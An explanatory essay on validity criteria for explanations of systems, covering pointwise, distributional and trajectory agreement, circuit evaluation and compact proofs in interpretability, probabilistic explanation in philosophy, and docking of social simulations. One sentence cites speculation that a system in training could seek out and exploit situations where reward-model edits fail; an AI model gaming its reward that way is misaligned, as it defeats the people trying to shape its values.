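# Must an explanation of a system match it case by case, in distribution or over time?

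## What does it mean for an explanation to match a system?

We can test an explanation of a system's behavior by comparing its predictions with what the system does. This target system may be a natural process such as the weather, a computer simulation, or a trained model such as a neural network, a program whose numerical settings come from examples rather than from a programmer. Physicists, economists, computer scientists and neural network researchers all run such tests, but they do not all mean the same thing when they say that an explanation fits.

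An explanation can match a system in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose a commuter's morning bus is often late, and she thinks rain is the cause because more people drive on wet days and the bus gets stuck in traffic. Her theory predicts that the bus will be late every morning it rains and on time every morning it does not. If it rains on 30 of 100 mornings and the bus is late on 30, the theory gets the frequency of late buses exactly right. But if only 12 of the late mornings were wet, it gets 36 mornings wrong: 18 wet mornings when the bus was on time and 18 dry mornings when it was late. She may also care whether late mornings come in runs, which neither count captures, because an employer who forgives one late arrival a week may not forgive four in a row.

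### The four parts of a validity criterion

The claim that an explanation matches a system is incomplete until we specify the observable (the feature of the behaviour being compared), the domain (the inputs or situations over which we compare it), the kind of agreement, and the tolerance (how large a gap still counts as a match). Together these four make up a validity criterion, the standard that an explanation has to meet.

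The observable for the bus might be the minutes of delay, whether the bus was late, or the share of mornings in a month when it was late. The philosophy paper *Distributional Counterfactual Dependence in the Special Sciences* (2026) lists means, variances, error rates and tail probabilities among the features an explanation may concern. It also notes that an account of the individual events may be more detailed and still answer a different question.

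Whether an explanation matches a system can depend on what is measured. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Under "greedy decoding" it always writes the most probable one. Suppose an experimenter intervenes by setting some part of the input or the machinery to a chosen value, and the leading token's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.55. If that token is still the most probable, and the most probable token is also unchanged at every later step, the text stays the same. An explanation that predicted "no effect" is then right about the text but wrong about the probabilities. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) concludes that an effect of exactly zero on the text is no evidence of equivalence, so claims of equivalence should rest on the probabilities. Conversely, a shift in probability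 at one position does not show that the model would have written anything different.

The domain matters because an explanation can hold on winter weekdays and fail on Sundays in August. For a sorting program, the domain might be every finite list of numbers. For a trained model, it is often the inputs the model is likely to receive in use. Comparing output frequencies also requires a probability for each input, since they depend on how often each input occurs.

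Most measured quantities can't be expected to match exactly, so an explanation needs a tolerance. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) counts two models' risk estimates as conflicting only when they differ by at least a threshold δ, and notes that a sensible threshold for decisions about patients may differ from one for predictions of reoffending. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty ways of scoring explanations on ten systems with known correct explanations. On a scale from 0 to 1, they required a good error score to give at most 0.10 to a valid explanation and at least 0.15 to an invalid one. They chose these cut-offs after seeing how the scores behaved on their own benchmark, so the cut-offs are reasonable but only conventions.

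### Three kinds of agreement

Here f is the target system, g is the explanation and D is the domain. On input x, the system does f(x) and the explanation predicts g(x).

Pointwise agreement means that g(x) = f(x) for every x in D. With a tolerance ε, it means that the distance between g(x) and f(x) is at most ε for every x in D.

Distributional agreement means that, for an input X drawn at random from D, g(X) and f(X) have the same probability distribution. That is, for every set A of possible outputs, g(X) is as likely to fall in A as f(X) is. This definition does not compare the two outputs on individual draws.

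Trajectory-level agreement applies when the output is a sequence over time (Y₀, Y₁, ..., Y_T). In the stronger form, the explanation and the system produce the same sequence whenever they start from the same state and receive the same inputs. In the weaker form, each possible sequence only has to be as probable under the explanation as it is under the system.

When the system is random, f(x) is not a single value, so these definitions need some care. One option is to treat the random draw as a further input u and compare g(x, u) with f(x, u). This works only if a given draw in the system has a counterpart in the explanation, and often it has none. For example, Méloux and colleagues used a textbook gas law to explain a simulated gas. The simulator generated new randomness on every run, and no rule paired those draws with anything in the law, so the comparison had to be distributional. The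 other option is to check, for each x in D, whether the system and the explanation give the same distribution of outputs. This conditional version is stricter than requiring equal overall frequencies. For a system without randomness, it reduces to pointwise agreement, because the distribution for each x puts all its weight on one value.

Méloux and colleagues sort the usual tests by type of system, with case-by-case error for deterministic systems, distances between distributions for random ones, and comparisons of whole trajectories for systems that evolve in time. This is a sensible default, but it does not always identify the right test, because a question about a deterministic system can be only about frequencies.

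### A coin and two classifiers

Let the input be a fair coin toss, with x = 1 for heads and x = 0 for tails. The target system reports the toss, f(x) = x, and the explanation predicts the opposite, g(x) = 1 − x. Each returns 1 half the time and 0 half the time, so their output distributions are identical even though they disagree on every toss.

The same example distinguishes an average of case-by-case errors from a distance between distributions. Both involve averaging over inputs, and people loosely describe both as matching "on average". The mean squared error is the average of (g(X) − f(X))². It compares the two outputs on each input before averaging, so it is a relaxed form of pointwise agreement. For the coin, every error has size 1, so the mean squared error is 1, the worst possible value for outputs of 0 and 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability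 distribution lies from another, depends only on the two lists of output probabilities, not on how the outputs are paired. For the coin, it is 0. The mean of the signed differences, which could also be called the "average error", is 0 as well, because the +1 on tails cancels the −1 on heads.

A mean squared error of zero guarantees equal distributions, since the outputs then coincide with probability 1. A small nonzero error doesn't show which cases the explanation gets wrong. If outputs are 0 or 1, for example, an error of 0.01 means that the explanation is wrong on one case in a hundred, which could be any of them. Anyone who cannot accept that has to use the largest error over the domain as the standard. Zennaro and colleagues used this worst case in earlier work on scoring explanations, while Méloux and colleagues preferred the average, partly because it is easier to estimate from a sample.

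In the classifier example, two programs answer yes or no to the same 100 questions, and each gets 90 right. They disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. If they get the same ten questions wrong, they agree on all 100, but if their errors fall on different questions, they disagree on 20. Both programs are 90% accurate in either case, so we can't tell from accuracy alone how often they agree.

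Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proved that if one classifier has error rate R and another has an error rate at most ε higher, they disagree on at most a share 2R + ε of the cases. With R = 0.10 and ε = 0.01, that is 21%. Their toy example reaches the bound. It has four simple classifiers, each right on 75 of 100 points, that make their mistakes on four separate groups of 25, so any two differ on exactly 50 points. In records of criminal defendants published by the news organisation ProPublica, they found a model only 1% less accurate than the best one that gave conflicting predictions for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which competing model was used. More recent work, such as *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026), also measures disagreement on individual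 cases by averaging over pairs of models that perform about equally well.

Suppose one of two such classifiers is the target system and someone offers the other as an explanation of it. Their equal accuracy is weak support for the explanation and doesn't even guarantee that the two match in distribution. Suppose 50 of the 100 correct answers are yes. If the target makes all ten of its errors on those, it returns yes 40 times, and if the explanation makes all ten of its errors on the other 50, it returns yes 60 times. Accuracy measures only how closely each classifier matches the correct answers, so two equally accurate classifiers can still differ substantially from each other.

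### Which agreement implies which

Pointwise agreement on D implies distributional agreement, however the inputs are distributed over D, because outputs that are equal in every case are equally frequent. The converse is false, as the coin example shows, but a partial converse holds. If g(X) and f(X) have the same distribution under every possible distribution of inputs over D, then g(x) = f(x) for every x in D, because the possible input distributions include those that put all the probability on one x. Distributional agreement can therefore be fragile, since unless the agreement is also pointwise, some change in the input distribution will break it. In the coin example, f and g match in distribution only because the coin is fair. If heads came up 70% of the time, f would return 1 on 70% of tosses and g on 30%.

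If two systems agree sequence by sequence, each sequence has the same probability in both, and this implies that their distributions are equal at each separate moment. Neither implication holds in reverse. Suppose one system tosses a fresh fair coin at every step, and another tosses a fair coin once and repeats the result forever. Each shows heads with probability 1/2 at any given moment, so comparing them one moment at a time reveals no difference. But the chance of heads on all of the first three steps is 1/8 for the first system and 1/2 for the second. Equal sequence probabilities don't guarantee that the sequences themselves agree, either. If two people each toss their own fair coin, their sequences have the same distribution, but the probability that their first ten tosses match is only 1/1,024.

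Whether pointwise agreement guarantees matching trajectories depends on what x and f(x) stand for. If f is the rule that takes a deterministic system from one state to the next, and g equals f on every state the system can reach, then both produce the same sequence from the same starting state, because each step passes the same state to the next. If g matches f only within a tolerance, a small error in one step becomes part of the input to the next and may grow. If f(x) is instead only the final state, g can match f exactly even when the explanation reaches that state by a different path.

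### "Observational equivalence" in different fields

Several disciplines have a term for systems or theories that observation cannot tell apart, and it is the same term with different contents.

Philosophers of science apply the term "observational equivalence" to whole theories. Two theories are observationally equivalent if they make the same predictions about every possible observation, including those nobody has made, so that no evidence could favour either. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination. The kind of agreement depends on what the theories predict, so theories that predict only probabilities can agree only in probabilities.

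For econometricians, who fit statistical models to economic data, two settings of a model's unknown quantities are observationally equivalent if they generate the same probability distribution of observable data. The idea belongs to the problem of identification, which Tjalling Koopmans treated in a 1949 *Econometrica* article. If two settings yield the same distribution, no amount of data will show which one is true. Some econometric definitions use conditional distributions instead. *Common Trends and Long-Run Identification in Nonlinear Structural VARs* (2024), for instance, requires identical conditional densities of the outcomes Y given the observed inputs X. The coin and its opposite would fail that test, because given heads one returns 1 and the other returns 0.

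A change to a model can leave the distribution of its data intact and still violate the model's assumptions. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (Gao, 2026) shows this with a model of how people form links. Two people connect if the pull of their observed traits, plus a hidden sociability score for each, is at least as large as a random shock. If we subtract the first person's score from everyone's score, and twice that score from every shock, each comparison comes out as before, so the links and the distribution of the data stay the same. But the model assumes that the scores are independent draws, and they no longer are, because the first person's score has been subtracted from each. Gao therefore defines a stricter relation, "modeling equivalence", which preserves the assumptions along with the data.

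Computer scientists call two program fragments observationally equivalent if either can replace the other inside any larger program where it fits without changing the value that program returns. James H. Morris introduced this definition as "extensional equivalence" in an MIT thesis at the end of the 1960s. It requires the fragments to match case by case across all surrounding programs, but only in the value returned. A fast and a slow sorting routine that sort lists identically are therefore equivalent, unless running time also counts.

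The domain is narrower still in work on explaining simulations and neural networks. Méloux and colleagues call observational equivalence the "most elementary criterion" for an explanation and define it as reproducing the system's measurable outputs under the natural input distribution, meaning the inputs the system ordinarily receives. An explanation can meet this criterion even if it fails on one bizarre input, provided that such an input practically never turns up. Morris's definition is stricter, since a program fragment that misbehaves in even one bizarre context is not equivalent to its replacement.

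## When must an explanation be right about every single case?

Morris's standard would be far too strict for most everyday explanations. The commuter can accept a theory of the bus that is wrong on a few odd mornings. But sometimes being right about most cases is not enough.

An explanation must be right about every case when one mistake can do more harm than thousands of correct answers do good. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) contrasts the tasks machine learning grew up around, such as reading handwriting and placing online advertisements, with high-stakes decisions, where a single false positive or false negative may be too many. That point is about a model's own errors, but it also applies to errors in explanations that people act on. If a hospital engineer checks an explanation of a dosing program instead of the program itself, and the explanation is wrong about one kind of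 patient, she will approve doses for those patients without having checked them.

People affected by a decision also have a claim to the reason for it (in some places lenders have a legal duty to give one). If an explanation holds for 90% of loan applicants, a rejected applicant still can't tell whether she is in the other 10%. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, argue that our trust in a decision depends on the quality of its justification, and that a rationalisation produced afterwards undermines that trust. Many common tools run a model on inputs similar to the case being explained and estimate from the outputs how much each feature contributed. When the features are strongly correlated, the credit can be divided among them in several ways, and at most one matches how the model used them. Lobet and Chiaromonte instead build networks that compute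 a separate set of weights for each input, multiply the features by those weights and add the results to get the output. The weights are therefore right about that case by construction. But a neural network still computes them, so the applicant does not learn why her weights came out as they did, or what they would be for the next person.

Guarantees are stricter still, because a single exception refutes a claim about all inputs. An error rate measured on test inputs can also understate how often exceptions will occur in use, because anyone who benefits from an exception will look for it and use it again. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the example of a reward model, a program that scores another system's behaviour during training. If engineers edit the reward model to fit human values better, the system in training may find the situations where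 the edits fail, though the paper acknowledges that this is speculation.

### How a small average error can hide a disaster

Suppose an explanation predicts the dose a program will set. For 9,999 patients in 10,000 it is off by 0.01 milligrams, and for the other it is off by 50. The average error is about 0.015 milligrams, the same as if the explanation were off by 0.015 for everyone, while the worst-case error is 50. Squaring the errors before averaging gives the bad case more weight, but the root mean squared error is still only 0.5 milligrams.

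A worst-case bound also limits the average, since if no error exceeds ε, the average can't either. But a bound on the average only weakly limits individual errors. With N equally likely cases, an average error of ε allows a single error as large as Nε, which here would be 150 milligrams.

Testing on a sample may not reveal the problem. A random sample of 1,000 patients has about a 90% chance of including no patient like the one with the bad prediction. A tester would need about 30,000 patients for a 95% chance of including one.

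uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso measured both kinds of error for three published circuits. A circuit is a part of a neural network that researchers claim produces a given behaviour, in this case the way a small language model completes a certain kind of sentence. One circuit is for "indirect object identification", where a sentence such as "Afterwards, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a necklace to" should continue with "Mary". The "docstring" circuit names the next undescribed parameter in the documentation of a piece of code. The "greater-than" circuit completes the end year of a period with a number higher than its start year.

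To run a circuit alone, they replaced the contributions from outside it with the same components' contributions on another input. They paired each of 1,000 inputs with each of 1,000 replacement inputs, and for each of the million pairs they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the full model's next-token probabilities and the circuit's.

| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum found |
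|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

These averages are not small, perhaps partly because the test paired inputs more freely than the original studies had, so the circuits did not look excellent even on average. But the averages didn't show which inputs the circuits failed on worst. For indirect objects, the worst inputs often involved a romantic object such as a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active only in such contexts. The greater-than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most probable continuation was the same as the full model's, so those cases were not failures for someone who cares only about the top token.

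Sampling can bound a percentile of the error but not the maximum, because an untested input could be worse than any in the sample. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 independent samples are enough for an estimate with a 95% chance of being at or above the true 99th percentile. Such an estimate doesn't limit the error in the last 1% of cases. Bounding the worst case requires checking every input or proving something about all of them.

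### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, showed how an account of a network's workings can shorten such a proof. They trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

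Examining the trained networks revealed how they pick out the largest number in a sequence. Each network gives every number a weight that grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. For the sequence 60, 59, 20, 3, about 77% of the weight falls on 60 and nearly all the rest on 59, so the network outputs 60.

Each proof combines a calculation that takes the network's numerical settings and returns a number b with a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design, the true accuracy is at least b. The explanation shortens the calculation by showing which combinations of inputs and components need no separate check. The researchers assume that anything left unexplained takes the value that would hurt accuracy most, so the bound holds whatever its actual value is.

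A proof that uses no explanation runs the network on every sequence. This gives the exact accuracy, 99.92%, but takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations.

Gross and colleagues got a much shorter proof by using the way the network mixes its inputs. They proved that the network must be right on a sequence if it is right on a set of simpler ones. Each simpler sequence has the same largest number and the same last number as the original, uses only numbers from the original, and contains at most three different numbers. Checking only the simpler sequences takes about 34 million (2²⁵) operations and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%.

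They then used the rest of the explanation, including the finding that a number's weight depends almost entirely on its size. This cut the work further, to about 2²¹ (2 million) operations, but the guarantee fell to 70.2%. Without one algebraic trick for adding quantities that vary by different amounts, it fell to 34.9%, and some cruder shortcuts gave bounds near zero.

A guarantee of 95.3% allows for up to about 790,000 wrong sequences, while the networks got about 13,000 wrong on average. Every sequence enters the count, but the guarantee is only about the share that the networks get right. Someone who cared about one particular sequence would have to check the calculation to see whether that sequence was proved correct or counted as wrong for lack of proof.

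A tighter bound can also indicate a more accurate explanation. One group of proofs treats a large table of weights inside the network as if it followed one simple pattern. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was tighter for networks whose table was closer to that pattern. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism on accuracy, which the bound measures, and simplicity, which the length of the proof measures.

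The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call "structureless" noise, the small irregular remainders left in several parts of the network after they took out the patterns they understood. In the real network these remainders do not build up into large errors, but nobody could explain why, so the proof had to assume they combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error. Gross and colleagues suggested that future work might settle for arguments about typical behaviour, which would mean giving up worst-case guarantees.

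Later researchers extended the method to networks that do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) and related operations, and again found that more detailed explanations gave better bounds. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which reviews this work, identifies the need to write each proof by hand as the main bottleneck for larger models. Separately, in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Hadad and colleagues use neural network verification software to find circuits that provably agree with the full model over a continuous region of inputs, which means pointwise agreement on infinitely many cases. But according to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), both approaches still work only on small models.

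### Exact agreement on a single prompt

Researchers cannot yet produce such proofs for large language models, and they often want to know only why a model gave one answer to one prompt. Perfect agreement is easy to get on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, built a simplified copy of a language model by replacing some of its processing steps with a trained substitute. The substitute consists of "features", units that often respond to something a person can name, such as a word that begins with a certain letter. When they ran the copy of an 18-layer test model unaided, it chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original had completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so easy completions did not inflate the score.

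An explanation that fails half the time is a poor guide to any particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore built a "local replacement model" for each prompt they wanted to study. They ran the original model on the prompt, recorded how far the substitute's output differed from the original's at each step, and added these differences back as fixed corrections. They also froze the attention pattern (which determines how much each token draws on earlier tokens) and some scaling factors at their values on that prompt. The local replacement model then matches the original exactly on that prompt, in both its output and its intermediate values.

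A small example shows why this match is no evidence for the explanation. Let the system be f(x) = x² and the explanation g(x) = x + 1. At x = 2 the system gives 4 and the explanation gives 3, so adding a correction of 1 makes them agree exactly. At x = 3 the system gives 9, but the corrected explanation gives 5. Starting with g(x) = 0 and adding a correction of 4 would also produce exact agreement at x = 2, yet it would explain nothing. Ameisen and colleagues similarly compare the copy to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but differs from it elsewhere. They add that the copy may use different mechanisms from the original even on the prompt where it matches.

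How much of the result depends on the corrections is more informative. On one example prompt, the share of the influence on the output that ran through features rather than corrections scored 0.61 out of 1 on a strict measure and 0.80 on a more lenient one. Another prompt was a request, written in scrambled letters, for malicious software. Almost everything the method found on the scrambled words was correction. The copy still matched the model's refusal exactly, but the researchers could not trace what had caused the refusal.

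Freezing the attention pattern can also leave the interesting part of the computation unexplained. When a model correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the explanation traced the answer "B" back to the option labelled B. It did not show how the model picked out 1945, because the model did that through attention.

For a new prompt, the researchers have to compute new corrections and a new attention pattern, so a match on one prompt implies nothing about the next. They have to test whether the same features do the same work on other prompts. For addition, they tested all 10,000 prompts that add two numbers from 0 to 99 and found features that recur across many sums. One such feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. For ordinary language, they wrote twelve prompts that the model completes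 with the word "during", but no feature was active on all twelve.

### Would a perfect explanation just be the original model?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that any separate explanation of an opaque model "must be wrong" about some cases. An explanation completely faithful to what the model computes would equal the model, and nobody would need the model any more. If an explanation disagrees with the model 10% of the time and people can't tell when, they can't trust the explanation or the model. She concludes that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can understand from the start.

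The first step of this argument treats models with the same outputs as the same model. But two procedures can agree on every input and take very different numbers of steps. A program that adds up the numbers from 1 to 1,000 performs 999 additions, while the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same total in three operations. Someone who had seen only the program would learn a lot from the formula.

The same thing can happen with trained models. A decision tree asks a series of questions about a case until it reaches a "leaf", which holds the answer, and a random forest takes a vote among many trees. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) looked for the smallest single tree that gives the same answer as a forest of ten trees on every possible input. For HTRU2, a dataset of candidate pulsars, the single tree had 11.9 leaves on average, against 42.6 in the forest. The tree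 was also smaller than the forest for records of criminal defendants (37.1 leaves against 46.7) and for credit data (39.2 against 47.3). It was larger for the other three datasets, including breast cancer, where it had 890 leaves against 61.

Some of this growth comes from inputs that never occur. A forest returns an answer even for a pregnant man, and an exact copy must return the same one. Vidal and colleagues removed every branch that no training case reached. This shrank a breast-cancer tree, built to be as shallow as possible, from 2,279 leaves to 36 and lowered its accuracy on new cases from 95.3% to 94.6%. The smaller tree still matches the forest on the training cases, but it is no longer guaranteed to match it on other inputs.

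*Free Lunch in the Forest* (Emine, Forel and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that removes redundant parts of a model while keeping its form. The program finds a smaller ensemble that agrees with the original on a limited set of inputs, then searches the whole input space for a disagreement. If it finds one, it adds that input to the set and tries again. If there is none, the two ensembles give the same output for every input. In most of the tests, ensembles of 50 small classifiers shrank to between 9 and 27, and in one test to 35.

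Rudin partly anticipates this reply when she says, in a parenthesis, that if a perfect explanation existed, the original model would have been interpretable all along. But that makes a model's interpretability depend on whether a short equivalent exists, even if nobody has found it. An undiscovered tree with twelve leaves doesn't help a doctor who has ten trees in front of her. Vidal and colleagues proved that finding such a tree is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance quickly. The same is true even of checking that a proposed tree agrees with the original model on every input.

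Rudin is wrong that perfect agreement leaves nothing to explain, but the breast-cancer tree shows that an explanation that agrees perfectly with a model can be useless to a reader. A complete table of the model's inputs and outputs is the extreme case. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) criticizes an earlier study for describing part of a network by listing what it did on every input, because the description was as long as the thing described and gave little insight. Where there is a choice of model, Rudin's practical advice still holds, since anyone who has found the twelve-leaf tree can use it instead of the forest, but the advice is less help to someone who has to explain a model already in use.

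Her argument about the tenth of explanations that are wrong holds only when nobody knows where the errors are. If we know that an explanation of a lending model fails only for applicants with no credit history, applicants who have one can still rely on it.

### Explanations that are false in detail

In *True Enough* (2017), the philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that a good explanation does not have to be true in every detail. She defends "felicitous falsehoods", idealisations that help us understand something even though they are not true of it. The ideal gas law, for example, describes a gas whose molecules take up no space and do not attract each other. No such gas exists, but the law shows why heating a sealed container raises the pressure, a relationship that a description of every molecule would obscure. For Elgin, an idealisation is acceptable when its departures from the truth make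 no difference to the purpose at hand.

This is a good argument against demanding exactness everywhere, but exactness still matters in some cases. A gas law based on a false assumption about molecules can still predict within tolerance for every gas an engineer will meet, and so pass a pointwise test for her purposes. It fails at very high pressures, where the size of the molecules and the forces between them begin to matter. Similarly, a simplified explanation may fail a person denied parole if it leaves out the detail that decided her case.

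Gross and colleagues explain the small transformers as if the order of the four numbers made no difference to the weights, but the weights depend slightly on position. When they deleted this dependence, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%, so this error is harmless for understanding how the network finds the largest number. In a proof, however, they had to allow for the worst effect position could have on any sequence. Allowances of this kind are why their short proofs guarantee only about 70% accuracy for networks that are right more than 99.9% of the time.

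## When is it enough to match frequencies and averages?

Gross and colleagues could prove claims about every input because their small transformers always give the same answer to the same four numbers. Many other systems can start in the same state and end differently. Two uranium atoms in the same state may decay a billion years apart, and a simulation that uses random numbers can end differently each time it runs. An explanation of such a system can be correct without reproducing any single outcome, as long as it gets the frequency of each outcome right. Matching frequencies can also be enough for some deterministic systems, such as the weather, whose long-run statistics are far easier to predict than the weather on any distant day.

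### Explaining what was unlikely to happen

A theory that supplies only probabilities may not be able to explain a single event. The philosopher Carl Hempel thought it could do so only when the event was highly probable, because he held that an explanation shows that the event was to be expected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* illustrates this with a patient called Jones, who takes penicillin for a streptococcus infection and recovers. On Hempel's account, the drug explains his recovery if most patients who take it recover, but not if fewer than half do.

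High probability is not enough to explain an event, though. A man who takes birth control pills is certain not to become pregnant, but the pills don't explain why. In *Statistical Explanation*, Salmon (1971) argued that an explanation cites the factors that change an event's probability, so an explained event need not have been expected. The pills are irrelevant for men because the probability of pregnancy is zero with or without them.

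Jeffrey (1969), in *Statistical Explanation vs. Statistical Inference*, argued that what we understand in such cases is the chance process, so the explanation is "the same no matter what the outcome". He made an exception for outcomes so probable that anyone making a decision could treat them as certain. Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, saw no reason for the exception. He imagined a wheel of fortune with 99 red stops and one black one. On Hempel's view, we can explain why the wheel stopped on red, but not why it stopped on black or at any particular red stop, since each stop has a chance of only 1 in 100. Yet the wheel can land on red only by landing on a particular red stop.

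Railton's main example is the decay of uranium-238. These atoms last 6.5 billion years on average, so the chance that a given atom will decay in the next year is about 1 in 6.5 billion. To explain such a decay, Railton starts from the physics of the nucleus, which allows a particle to escape through an energy barrier that it could not cross in classical physics. From this he derives a law that any undisturbed atom of uranium-238 has probability 1 − e^(−λt) of decaying within a time t, where λ is a constant for that kind of atom. He applies the law to the atom, then adds that it did decay. This explains how the decay could happen without implying that it had to happen or that anyone should have expected it. If the physics is right, there is no further reason why this atom decayed and its neighbour did not.

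Seeing one atom decay gives almost no evidence for the decay law. But a gram of uranium-238 contains about 2.5 × 10²¹ atoms, so the law predicts about 12,000 decays a second, which a detector can check. Frequencies in large samples therefore provide the evidence for an explanation of a single atom.

Some philosophers still think that high probabilities explain events better than low ones. D. H. Mellor held in 1976 that a good explanation raises an event's probability to a high value, so a smoker's cancer is not well explained if its probability is below one half. Strevens, in *Do Large Probabilities Explain Better?*, argues that explanatory practice in statistical physics supports a preference for high probabilities. *A Defense of Low-Probability Scientific Explanations* replies that biology is a better test, and that biologists came to favour theories that gave outcomes the correct probabilities,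 high or low.

The reply seems right about matching a system. If both parents carry one copy of a gene for a recessive disease, each child has a 1 in 4 chance of having the disease. A theory that put the chance at 9 in 10 would make each sick child less surprising, but it would be wrong about how many children fall ill. Other philosophers hold that a probabilistic theory explains only the probabilities, not single events. Even if they are right, the test of the theory is the same, because its probabilities still have to be correct.

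All of this assumes that the process is really random. In Railton's example, 99% of patients with infectious mononucleosis develop swollen lymph glands. If the exceptions occur at random, there is nothing more to say about why one patient's glands stayed normal. But if 1% of patients have an undiscovered condition that prevents swelling, the 99% figure only reflects how common each kind of patient is, and a case-by-case explanation exists that nobody has found yet.

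### Docking two simulated societies

The programmer of a computer simulation knows where chance comes in, but it can still be hard to tell whether two simulations give the same results. In *Aligning Simulation Models*, Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996) tried to tell by making one simulation reproduce the results of another. They called this "docking", after what two different spacecraft do when they join.

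The target was Robert Axelrod's model of how culture spreads. It consists of a square grid of agents, which might represent villages. Each agent has several cultural attributes, such as language or style of dress, and each attribute has one of several values. At each step the program picks an agent, one of its neighbours and one attribute, all at random. If the two agents have the same value for that attribute, the first agent copies its neighbour on some other attribute where they differ. Similar neighbours therefore influence each other more often and become more similar still. The run stops when every pair of neighbours is either identical or different in every attribute. Axelrod then counted the "regions", or connected areas with the same culture. Most surprisingly, he found that the number of regions first rises and then falls as the grid gets larger.

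The other simulation was Sugarscape, by Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell, in which agents move around a landscape, eat sugar, reproduce, trade, fight and catch diseases. It had about 20,000 lines of code, compared with 1,500 for Axelrod's model. To dock the two, Epstein and Axtell put one agent on every cell, stopped the agents from moving, let them interact only with their four nearest neighbours, and replaced Sugarscape's rule for cultural change with Axelrod's. Two months later, Axtell noticed that the active agent changed in Axelrod's model, whereas its neighbour changed in Sugarscape. This difference mattered because agents at the edge of the grid have fewer neighbours, so he corrected it and reran the simulations.

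They first compared the models on a 10 × 10 grid with nine combinations of attributes and values, running each model ten times per combination. In five of the nine, every run of both models ended with a single region. The average numbers of regions in the other four were as follows.

| Attributes | Values per attribute | Axelrod's model | Sugarscape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 15 | 20.0 | 21.3 |
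| 10 | 15 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 15 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

They used the Mann–Whitney test to check whether these differences could be due to chance. The test pairs each run of one model with each run of the other, which gives 100 pairs here, and counts how often each model has the higher result. If the models behave alike, each should be higher in about 50 pairs. A difference counts as significant when the smaller count is 23 or less, which did not happen in any of the comparisons.

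They then used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the models on three sizes of grid, with five attributes, fifteen values and 40 runs of each model. For every number k, the test compares the share of each model's runs that ended with at most k regions, and it measures the largest gap between the two shares. With 40 runs of each model, a gap above 0.304 counts as a difference at the 5% level. The gap was 0.225 on the 5 × 5 grid and 0.175 on the 10 × 10 grid, but 0.5 on the 20 × 20 grid, where Axelrod's model averaged 16.25 regions and Sugarscape averaged 9.23.

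Axtell and colleagues traced the failure to a difference they had noticed earlier but thought too small to matter. Sugarscape activates every agent once, in shuffled order, before reshuffling, while Axelrod's program picks an agent at random each time. In 400 random picks from 400 agents, about 37% of the agents are never active and about 26% are active more than once. They think Sugarscape's more even schedule spreads influence more uniformly and so leaves fewer separate cultures. When they switched Sugarscape to random picks, its average on the 20 × 20 grid rose to 14.8, and the tests no longer showed a difference in any of the twelve comparisons.

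Once the models were docked, they could change one feature at a time to see its effect. In the setting that had averaged 21.3 regions, allowing the agents to move reduced the average number of cultures to 1.1. Pairing agents at random, regardless of location, left a single culture in each of the ten runs.

From this work they drew three standards for calling two models equivalent. "Numerical identity" means the models give exactly the same numbers, which they did not expect of models that involve chance. "Distributional equivalence" means statistical tests cannot distinguish the models' distributions of results. "Relational equivalence" means the models show the same relationship among their results, for example that some quantity falls as the population grows.

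Relational equivalence is the least demanding of the three. Sugarscape met it even before the change to random picks, because its average was already lower on the 20 × 20 grid than on the 10 × 10 grid. That is enough to tell whether Axelrod's rule can leave a larger territory with fewer cultures. It is not enough to predict how many cultures remain, since 9.23 is 43% below 16.25. Relational equivalence is also weak evidence that two models work the same way, because very different mechanisms can produce a quantity that rises and then falls.

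### Failing to find a difference

Two models may differ even when a test finds no difference between them. Both tests assume that the two distributions are the same (the null hypothesis) and reject that assumption only if the data would be very unlikely under it. With few runs, even a large observed difference may not be unlikely enough to reject it. If the researchers had run each model ten times instead of 40 on the 20 × 20 grid, the threshold for rejection would have been about 0.6, and the test would not have rejected the match over the gap of 0.5. With 10,000 runs of each, the threshold would have been about 0.02, and the test might have rejected the match over a difference too small to matter.

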